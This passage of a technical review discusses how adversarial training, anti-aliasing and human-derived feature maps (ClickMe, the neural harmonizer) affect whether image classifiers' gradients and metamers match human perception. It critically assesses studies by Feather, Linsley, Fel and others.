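Kaur and colleagues smoothed their network using noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, 65 times as large as 0.008. For small noise, the implied penalty on the input gradient grows with the noise variance, so it would be about 4,200 times stronger. That formula isn't accurate at 0.5, but the gap is so large that the two kinds of training are hardly comparable. Random L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 are also at least 16 times smaller than this noise. The CIFAR-10 experiments of Srinivas and colleagues also suggest that this difference matters, because noise training aligned gradients only when the noise was strong enough.

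Averaging gradients at test time could also contribute. Kaur and colleagues averaged the gradient over noisy copies of the image at every step, as SmoothGrad does, while Feather and colleagues followed the gradient of a single network without added noise.

Both explanations are hypotheses. The experiments also have different targets, since Kaur and colleagues raised a class score while a metamer must match all the activations at a stage. One could settle the matter by making metamers from a ResNet-50 trained at σ = 0.5, with and without averaging its activations over noisy copies, and showing both sets to people in the same 16-way task.

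### Aliasing and a comparison with VOneNet

Feather and colleagues also compared two versions of AlexNet that had gained some robustness without adversarial training. VOneAlexNet has a fixed, noisy model of the primary visual cortex as its first stage. LowpassAlexNet has changes that reduce aliasing, a distortion that arises when a network shrinks its feature maps.

Suppose a row of pixels alternates between white and black, with the values 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. Keeping every second value gives 1, 1, 1, the same as for a completely white row. If the pattern shifts by one pixel, the result is 0, 0, 0, the same as for a black row. The later layers therefore receive the same input for fine stripes as for a plain surface, and a tiny shift changes that input completely. A lowpass filter prevents this by removing the finest patterns before the network discards any values. Averaging each neighbouring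 pair, for instance, gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 for either version of the stripes.

Many networks shrink their feature maps without a lowpass filter. Aliasing can therefore create metamers that look nothing like the original to people, such as fine stripes in place of a plain white surface. If the network keeps every second value, the gradient reaches only the kept pixels, so following it can add fine stripes to the image. Averaging pairs first gives both pixels in a pair the same gradient, so the lowpass filter works partly like a smoothness prior built into the network.

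LowpassAlexNet and VOneAlexNet were about equally robust to adversarial perturbations, and more robust than a standard AlexNet. They also did similarly well on two other kinds of attack. But people recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers far better than VOneAlexNet's (F = 71.7, P < 0.0001, partial η² > 0.79), and the difference depended strongly on the model stage (F = 21.8, P < 0.0001). Reducing aliasing greatly improved recognition at the intermediate stages but did little at the final ones.

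The comparison shows that two networks can be equally robust while their intermediate layers discard very different information. It is weaker evidence about the gradients of class scores, because these depend on the final stage, where LowpassAlexNet still did poorly. Both networks were somewhat robust, so the comparison doesn't show alignment without robustness.

Aliasing may explain VOneNet's poorer result, since its filters also limit the fine detail in its gradients. Its front end doesn't prevent aliasing in later layers and may even cause some itself. In Dapello and colleagues' design, the front end samples 56 positions across 8 degrees of the visual field, or 7 per degree. At that rate, stripes finer than 3.5 cycles per degree are aliased, but the filters respond to stripes of up to 5.6 cycles per degree. Nobody appears to have tested whether denser sampling would make VOneNet's metamers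 more recognisable.

### How well robustness predicts recognition

Across 26 networks, those with higher adversarial robustness tended to have more recognisable final-stage metamers. The rank correlation was 0.73 (P < 0.001), where 1 would mean identical rankings. Feather and colleagues measured robustness as accuracy under attack relative to clean accuracy, averaged over attacks with an L2 budget of 3 and an L∞ budget of 4/255.

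Most of this correlation came from the gap between adversarially trained networks and the rest. To look within the adversarially trained group, Feather and colleagues tested 25 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. These networks varied considerably in robustness and in how recognisable their metamers were, but the correlation between the two was only 0.31 and not significant (P = 0.099). Feather and colleagues conclude that something about adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable, but that robustness itself does not drive the effect.

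The data don't fully support that conclusion. With 25 networks, a correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.6. The off-manifold account of Srinivas and colleagues also doesn't imply a steady rise, because alignment in their CIFAR-10 experiments peaked at an intermediate level of robustness. Robustness hardly varies among the networks without adversarial training, since standard networks have almost none at these budgets. Separating the effect of adversarial training from that of robustness would require networks that are strongly robust for another reason, such as training with a gradient penalty, and the study included none.

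Robustness to unusual images was no better a predictor. The correlation was −0.16 with accuracy on corrupted photographs from ImageNet-C and −0.17 with a set of tests that includes line drawings and silhouettes, and neither was significant. Better accuracy on unusual or degraded images, which researchers often report for very large models, therefore does little to predict whether people would recognise images made from those models' gradients.

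How well a network predicts brain activity wasn't much of a guide to how recognisable its metamers were either. Feather and colleagues compared recognisability with scores for predicting neural responses in four visual areas of the macaque brain. They found modest correlations for two of the areas, but none was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. They also caution that the brain may still have the representations of a model that fails the metamer test, but that these aren't sufficient to account for human recognition.

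### Recognition by other networks

Networks with similar training and architectures might recognise each other's metamers even when people can't. Feather and colleagues tested each network on the metamers of all the others. Most networks failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50, and did little better on those from self-supervised networks. They recognised metamers from adversarially trained networks significantly more often (P < 0.0001). Other networks also recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers more often than those of the standard AlexNet or VOneAlexNet, mainly at intermediate stages.

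Across 219 stages of different networks, human recognition of a stage's metamers correlated strongly with their average recognition by other networks. Much of what a standard network ignores is therefore peculiar to that network. Adversarial training appears to remove some of these peculiarities. Other networks recognised metamers from adversarially trained networks more often, which would not have happened if the training had instead taught those networks to ignore new things that other networks do not.

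People might have individual peculiarities of this kind too, and then the failures would be weaker evidence of a difference between networks and human vision. Testing this would require making metamers for one person's visual system, which nobody can do. Feather and colleagues respond that adversarial training and reduced aliasing lessened the problem in networks, so a recognition system need not have it to the same degree.

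This result suggests that standard networks could produce recognisable images if each image had to match several networks at once. If the networks are insensitive to different changes in an image, fewer unrecognisable images will match them all. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried this by switching between networks every ten steps of the search. One ensemble contained a ConvNeXt, an AlexNet, a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-18, none of them adversarially trained. The researchers matched activations at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth.

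At 80% depth, metamers from single networks were mostly unrecognisable, while those from the ensemble of standard convolutional networks still showed recognisable objects. Lukas and colleagues measured this by giving the metamers to about 25 other networks, which on average classified 42% of late-stage metamers correctly, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments. An ensemble of standard Vision Transformers did not produce recognisable late-stage metamers. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often misclassified.

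The convolutional ensemble could be a rare example of a model that produces recognisable images without an image prior, adversarial training or much robustness. Its robustness is unmeasured, but averaging ordinary networks gave little protection in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's tests. However, the quality of the ensemble's images comes from combining several networks, whose individual gradients remain noisy. Activations at 80% depth also retain more detail than a class score does. Most importantly, no people took part in the study. The strong correlation in Feather and colleagues' results makes other networks a reasonable substitute for human participants, but it was established for metamers of single networks.

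### Peripheral vision and searches guided by people

In the 16-way task, a metamer can look quite different from its original as long as people can name the object. Harrington and Deza (2022), in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, used a stricter test by asking whether people could tell the two images apart. They showed the images at different distances from the point where participants were looking, because vision becomes less precise towards the edge of the visual field.

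The researchers made each image by adjusting noise to match activations in the second-to-last layer of either a standard or an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The comparison images were "texforms", which come from a model of peripheral vision and keep the broad layout of a picture but scramble its local texture. Twelve people completed two tasks, with each image visible for 100 milliseconds. In one, they picked the odd one out of three images in the periphery. In the other, they saw an image at the centre and chose which of two peripheral images matched it.

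People could almost always tell the standard network's images from the originals, wherever they appeared. With the adversarially trained network's images, performance fell towards chance in the far periphery, at slightly more than 30 degrees from the centre. Performance with texforms followed a very similar curve. Harrington and Deza suggest that adversarially trained networks capture something like the processing of peripheral vision.

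The similarity between the results for the texforms and the robust network's images is partly a product of the design. Before the experiment, the researchers adjusted the texforms so that their distortion matched that of the robust network's images on an automatic measure of image quality. Two sets of equally distorted images can be equally hard to distinguish from their originals even if the models that produced them work differently. The difference between the standard and robust networks is more reliable, because the same procedure produced both sets of images. It adds to the evidence that adversarial training preserves more of what people see, even at the second-to-last layer.

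In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) reversed the approach by starting from a photograph instead of noise. They changed the photograph in directions that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 responds to, and used people's answers to adjust the size of the change until it was barely noticeable. The changes affected the correlations between features at an early, middle or late layer. Eight people judged whether a third image was identical to the first or the second, across 54 combinations of layer, direction and position in the visual field.

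Changes based on the early layer had to be larger before people noticed them, whether Kamao and colleagues measured them by contrast or with three image-similarity metrics. This suggests that the network's early layer responds to some differences that people barely see. Such excess sensitivity is consistent with the finding that early-stage metamers are easy to recognise. It also means adversarial training hasn't made every layer of the network equally human-like.

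Kamao and colleagues suggest that the early filters may be the cause, because they cover only 7 by 7 pixels and lack coarse patterns. But the method may also put the early layer at a disadvantage. It estimated a few directions from 1,000 images and used the same ones for every photograph. If people's sensitivity to low-level changes depends more on the particular photograph, those directions would poorly predict which changes they notice.

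## Attacks on more accurate networks and the features people use

The metamer experiment compared training methods but leaves open how greater accuracy affects a network's gradients. ImageNet classifiers have become far more accurate over the past decade, mostly without adversarial training. If they improved by learning to use the features people use, an attack on an accurate network would have to change those features. *Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 283 networks, including 127 convolutional networks and 123 Vision Transformers. Attacks on the more accurate networks needed larger perturbations, but these overlapped less with the parts of the picture that matter to people.

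### How people marked the important features

The human data come from ClickMe, an online game that Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) describe in *Learning what and where to attend*. A player saw an ImageNet picture with its class name and painted over the parts most useful for recognising the object. A neural network received only the painted parts. The player scored if the correct class was among its top five guesses within seven seconds, with more points for faster recognition. A total of 1,235 players made 472,946 maps of 196,499 pictures in 2017, or about 2.4 per picture. A picture's ClickMe map shows how often players painted each location. Players mostly painted the faces of animals and the fronts of vehicles.

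Two players' maps of the same picture had an average rank correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.18 for maps of different pictures. The second figure is above zero probably because the objects in ImageNet pictures tend to be near the centre. Players didn't seem to adapt to their partner's quirks, since the 200 most frequent players succeeded in 53.6% of rounds in both the first and second halves of their games.

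Linsley and colleagues tested whether the marked features matter for recognition by giving 120 other people about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden picture showed an animal. People reached their best accuracy with 6% of the pixels visible when ClickMe maps determined which pixels to show, but they needed the whole picture when the choice was based on maps of what draws attention in free viewing.

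### Larger attacks in less relevant places

*Adversarial Alignment* used 1,000 test images with ClickMe maps, one from each ImageNet class. For each image and network, the researchers ran three steps of PGD under an L2 budget and used binary search to find the smallest budget that changed the network's prediction. They call the average L2 size of these attacks the network's perturbation tolerance.

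Their other measure, adversarial alignment, is the rank correlation between an attack and the picture's ClickMe map, averaged over all pictures. Suppose people rank the parts of a picture, from least to most important, as sky, grass, body and face. An attack changes these by 2, 1, 3 and 9 units. Its ranking swaps only sky and grass, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15), or 0.8. The score depends only on the ranking of the changes by size, so it would be the same if the change to the face were 900 units, or if it were pure static instead of a recognizable pattern.

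Perturbation tolerance rose with ImageNet accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.70), while adversarial alignment fell (−0.53). The most accurate network, a large Vision Transformer called EVA, had 89.57% accuracy and an adversarial alignment of −0.15, so attacks on it tended to avoid the parts of pictures that people marked. MixNet-L, a convolutional network with 78.98% accuracy, had an alignment of 0.38. Attacks on most networks were either large and outside the parts people marked or small and roughly within them. Adversarially trained networks were a partial exception, since attacks on them were large and matched those parts moderately well, but these networks were much less accurate.

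EVA's perturbation tolerance was close to that of adversarially trained ResNet-50s, but a three-step attack can't establish that EVA is robust, because a weak attack finds larger perturbations than are needed to fool the network. The researchers repeated part of the study with a slower, stronger attack on 100 networks and 100 pictures. The two attacks ranked the networks fairly similarly (0.71 for tolerance and 0.87 for alignment), but similar rankings are little evidence of absolute robustness. The standard Swin Transformer that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested was also highly accurate, yet it had no robustness to AutoAttack.

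Some of EVA's apparent tolerance could also come from its input size. Its input images are 336 by 336 pixels, whereas many networks use 224 by 224. The same change per pixel has an L2 norm 1.5 times as large on the larger image.

### Accuracy, architecture and background

The trend in adversarial alignment doesn't show the effect of scale or accuracy alone, because newer networks also differ in architecture and training data. Many of the most accurate networks are Vision Transformers, which had significantly lower adversarial alignment than convolutional networks.

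Architecture is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared ClickMe maps with the input gradients of 84 networks, most of them convolutional. They divided each network's correlation with the human maps by 0.66, the agreement between two halves of the human participants. The best network, DenseNet121, scored 38%. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with the highest accuracy of the 84 (85.8%), scored only 22%, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. Alignment still declined among the more accurate networks when the researchers shrank the maps by factors of 4 and 16, so pixel-level noise can't fully explain the decline.

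As a baseline for these percentages, Fel and colleagues averaged the ClickMe maps into a single map and used it for every picture. This map, which contains little more than a bias towards the centre, did at least as well as half of the networks.

They suggest that accurate networks may rely on shortcuts in ImageNet, such as backgrounds that tend to occur with a class. A network that does so will match ClickMe maps poorly, but its gradients could still be perceptually meaningful. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that the background is part of the signal when it predicts the class. A gradient that turns grass into water on the way from "cow" to "duck" makes visual sense, even though ClickMe players would mostly have painted the animals. A falling match with ClickMe maps is therefore evidence that networks use different features from people, but not that their gradients have become noisier.

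### The neural harmonizer

Fel and colleagues also developed a way to train networks on the human maps, called the neural harmonizer. It adds a term to the ordinary classification loss that compares the network's input gradient with the ClickMe map:

$$\mathcal L=\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big\|\,z\big(P_i(g)\big)^{+}-z\big(P_i(\phi)\big)^{+}\Big\|_2+\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2$$

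Here g is the saliency map computed from the input gradient, φ is the ClickMe map and θ is the network's weights. P_i blurs and shrinks a map to level i of a pyramid, starting at full size. The function z shifts and scales a map to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the plus sign means that negative values become zero. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the human-map term and of an ordinary penalty on large network weights, respectively. The pyramid is useful because the human maps are imprecise. At coarse levels, a network can match the general location of a face even if it misses the exact pixels.

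If people mark only the last of four regions, their map might be φ = (0, 0, 0, 4). Applying z and setting negative values to zero turns it into (0, 0, 0, 1.73). The saliency maps (2, 2, 2, 6) and (200, 200, 200, 600) give the same result, so both have zero loss at this level, while (0, 0, 4, 0) has a loss of 2.45. So the harmonizer rewards a network for being most sensitive in the right place. Unlike a gradient penalty, it doesn't reward shorter gradients, and it allows considerable sensitivity elsewhere.

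Training used all of ImageNet and no adversarial examples, with the extra term applied only to pictures that had a ClickMe map. Harmonising a Vision Transformer raised its match with the maps of held-out pictures from 28.7% to 72.6% and its accuracy by 4%. *Adversarial Alignment* used the same method on more networks. The table shows the version of each that best matched the human maps.

| Harmonised network | ImageNet accuracy | Match with ClickMe maps |
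|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 69.3% | 61.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.2% | 45.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.5% | 52.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 72.6% |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 75.8% | 74.5% |
| MaxViT Tiny | 78.1% | 59.0% |

Increasing λ₁ from 1 to 10 raised MaxViT's match from 45.3% to 59.0% and lowered its accuracy by only half a percentage point. ConvNeXt's match stayed between 71% and 75%, with no steady trend.

Attacks on harmonised networks also matched the ClickMe maps better than attacks on any other network. In one example, the attack distorted a monkey's face and left the rest of the picture almost untouched. The harmonised ResNet-50 had an average perturbation tolerance of 14.69, compared with 23.95 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that was 14% less accurate. Both values exceed 10, the stated upper limit of the search, so they must be on a different scale from the search budgets and can't be compared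 with the L2 budgets in other studies.

### Does the harmonizer fit its own test?

The better match between attacks and human maps follows almost directly from the training. A single L2 step changes the picture in proportion to the loss gradient, so the attack is strongest where that gradient is largest. Three steps are unlikely to change this pattern much. The harmonizer trains a closely related gradient to be largest where people clicked, and the evaluation measures whether gradient-based attacks fall there. The result shows that the training carries over to new pictures, but it is weak evidence that the network has become more human-like in other ways.

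Some of Fel and colleagues' other tests are more independent. In one, harmonised networks also matched maps from Clicktionary, an earlier game in which both partners were people, though this test again uses gradients. *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017), which introduced Clicktionary, had found only a weak association between the Clicktionary maps and those of a standard VGG16.

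A timed experiment gradually revealed the features that people had marked as important, and compared how quickly accuracy rose for 199 people and for the networks. Harmonizing a Vision Transformer made its accuracy curve more like the human one, although the training hadn't included this task. Because the experiment didn't use gradients, the network's decisions must have changed, not just its gradient maps. But the transformer's attention, which determines how it combines parts of a picture, did not move closer to the ClickMe maps (the correlation was 0.38 with the harmonizer and 0.393 without).

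Even if a network's gradients matched ClickMe maps perfectly, following them might not produce a recognizable object, because a ClickMe map has only one number per location and covers only the correct class. It can show that a goldfinch's head matters, but not which pixels should become yellower or what would turn the bird into a dog. Ganz and colleagues trained directly for aligned gradients by giving the network a direction of change for every pixel and every class, which is far more information than the harmonizer provides.

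If the harmonizer's saliency maps discard the sign of the gradient, harmonised networks could have gradients whose sign flips over short distances, like the edge-trained network of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. Harmonised networks tolerate larger perturbations, which is some evidence against this, but only under a weak attack. AutoAttack at several perturbation sizes would show how robust the networks are, and a large-epsilon targeted attack would show whether their gradients produce recognisable objects. There seem to be no published results from either test.

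Human maps can also be used in adversarial training. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) weighted the training perturbations using records of where bird experts looked. The network's saliency maps had covered the whole bird, while the experts concentrated on parts such as the head, and training increased the overlap between the two. The method may help direct a robust network's attention, but it can't show what human data achieve without adversarial examples.

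### Newer and larger models

No one seems to have repeated the 2023 attack measurements on newer models. The closest update is *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), which compares networks with human feature maps and with neurons in the monkey inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of object recognition. Networks predicted these neurons better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, then worse as it rose further. EVA-02, a 2023 network that exceeded human accuracy in the paper's test, did no better than a small network from 2019.

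The match with ClickMe maps followed a similar pattern. It was highest for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which accounted for about half of the variance in the human maps, and it fell sharply among more accurate networks. In 2022, DenseNet121 had the best match, even though the comparison included networks trained for robustness. The rankings may differ partly because the later study used smoothed gradients. The overall decline has appeared in several analyses, but they come from the same group and rely largely on the same human maps, so an independent replication would be useful.

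In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) extracted features from six Vision Transformers, showed people examples of what activated each feature, and asked them to click where it would appear in a new picture. On a scale where chance is 50, people scored 86 for a standard classifier of the same size as the larger pretrained models, 79.7 for CLIP, 79.6 for DINOv3, 71.4 for SigLIP and 71 for DINOv2. These scores did not correlate with the models' performance on other tasks. The experiment tested features near the networks' output, not their input gradients, but it gives no reason to expect that more capable models will become easier for people to understand.

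In all of these comparisons, the models differ in more than accuracy. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) kept the architecture and data fixed and changed only the training objective. Its networks are joint energy-based models, which learn both to classify pictures and to estimate how probable a picture is. A setting α controls the balance, from pure classification at 0 to pure modelling of pictures at 1. Intermediate values of α gave the best match with ClickMe maps and the best results on five other comparisons with people.

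This suggests that the training objective can bring a network closer to the features people use without human maps or adversarial examples. It could also matter for image synthesis because the generative part of the training, like CLIP-JEM's added loss, works against gradients that lead to unnatural images, whereas the harmonizer only controls where gradients are large. But the ImageNet versions work on the compressed output of a pretrained autoencoder, so a synthesis test on them would have to separate the classifier's contribution from the autoencoder's. The CIFAR-10 versions may be simpler to test first.
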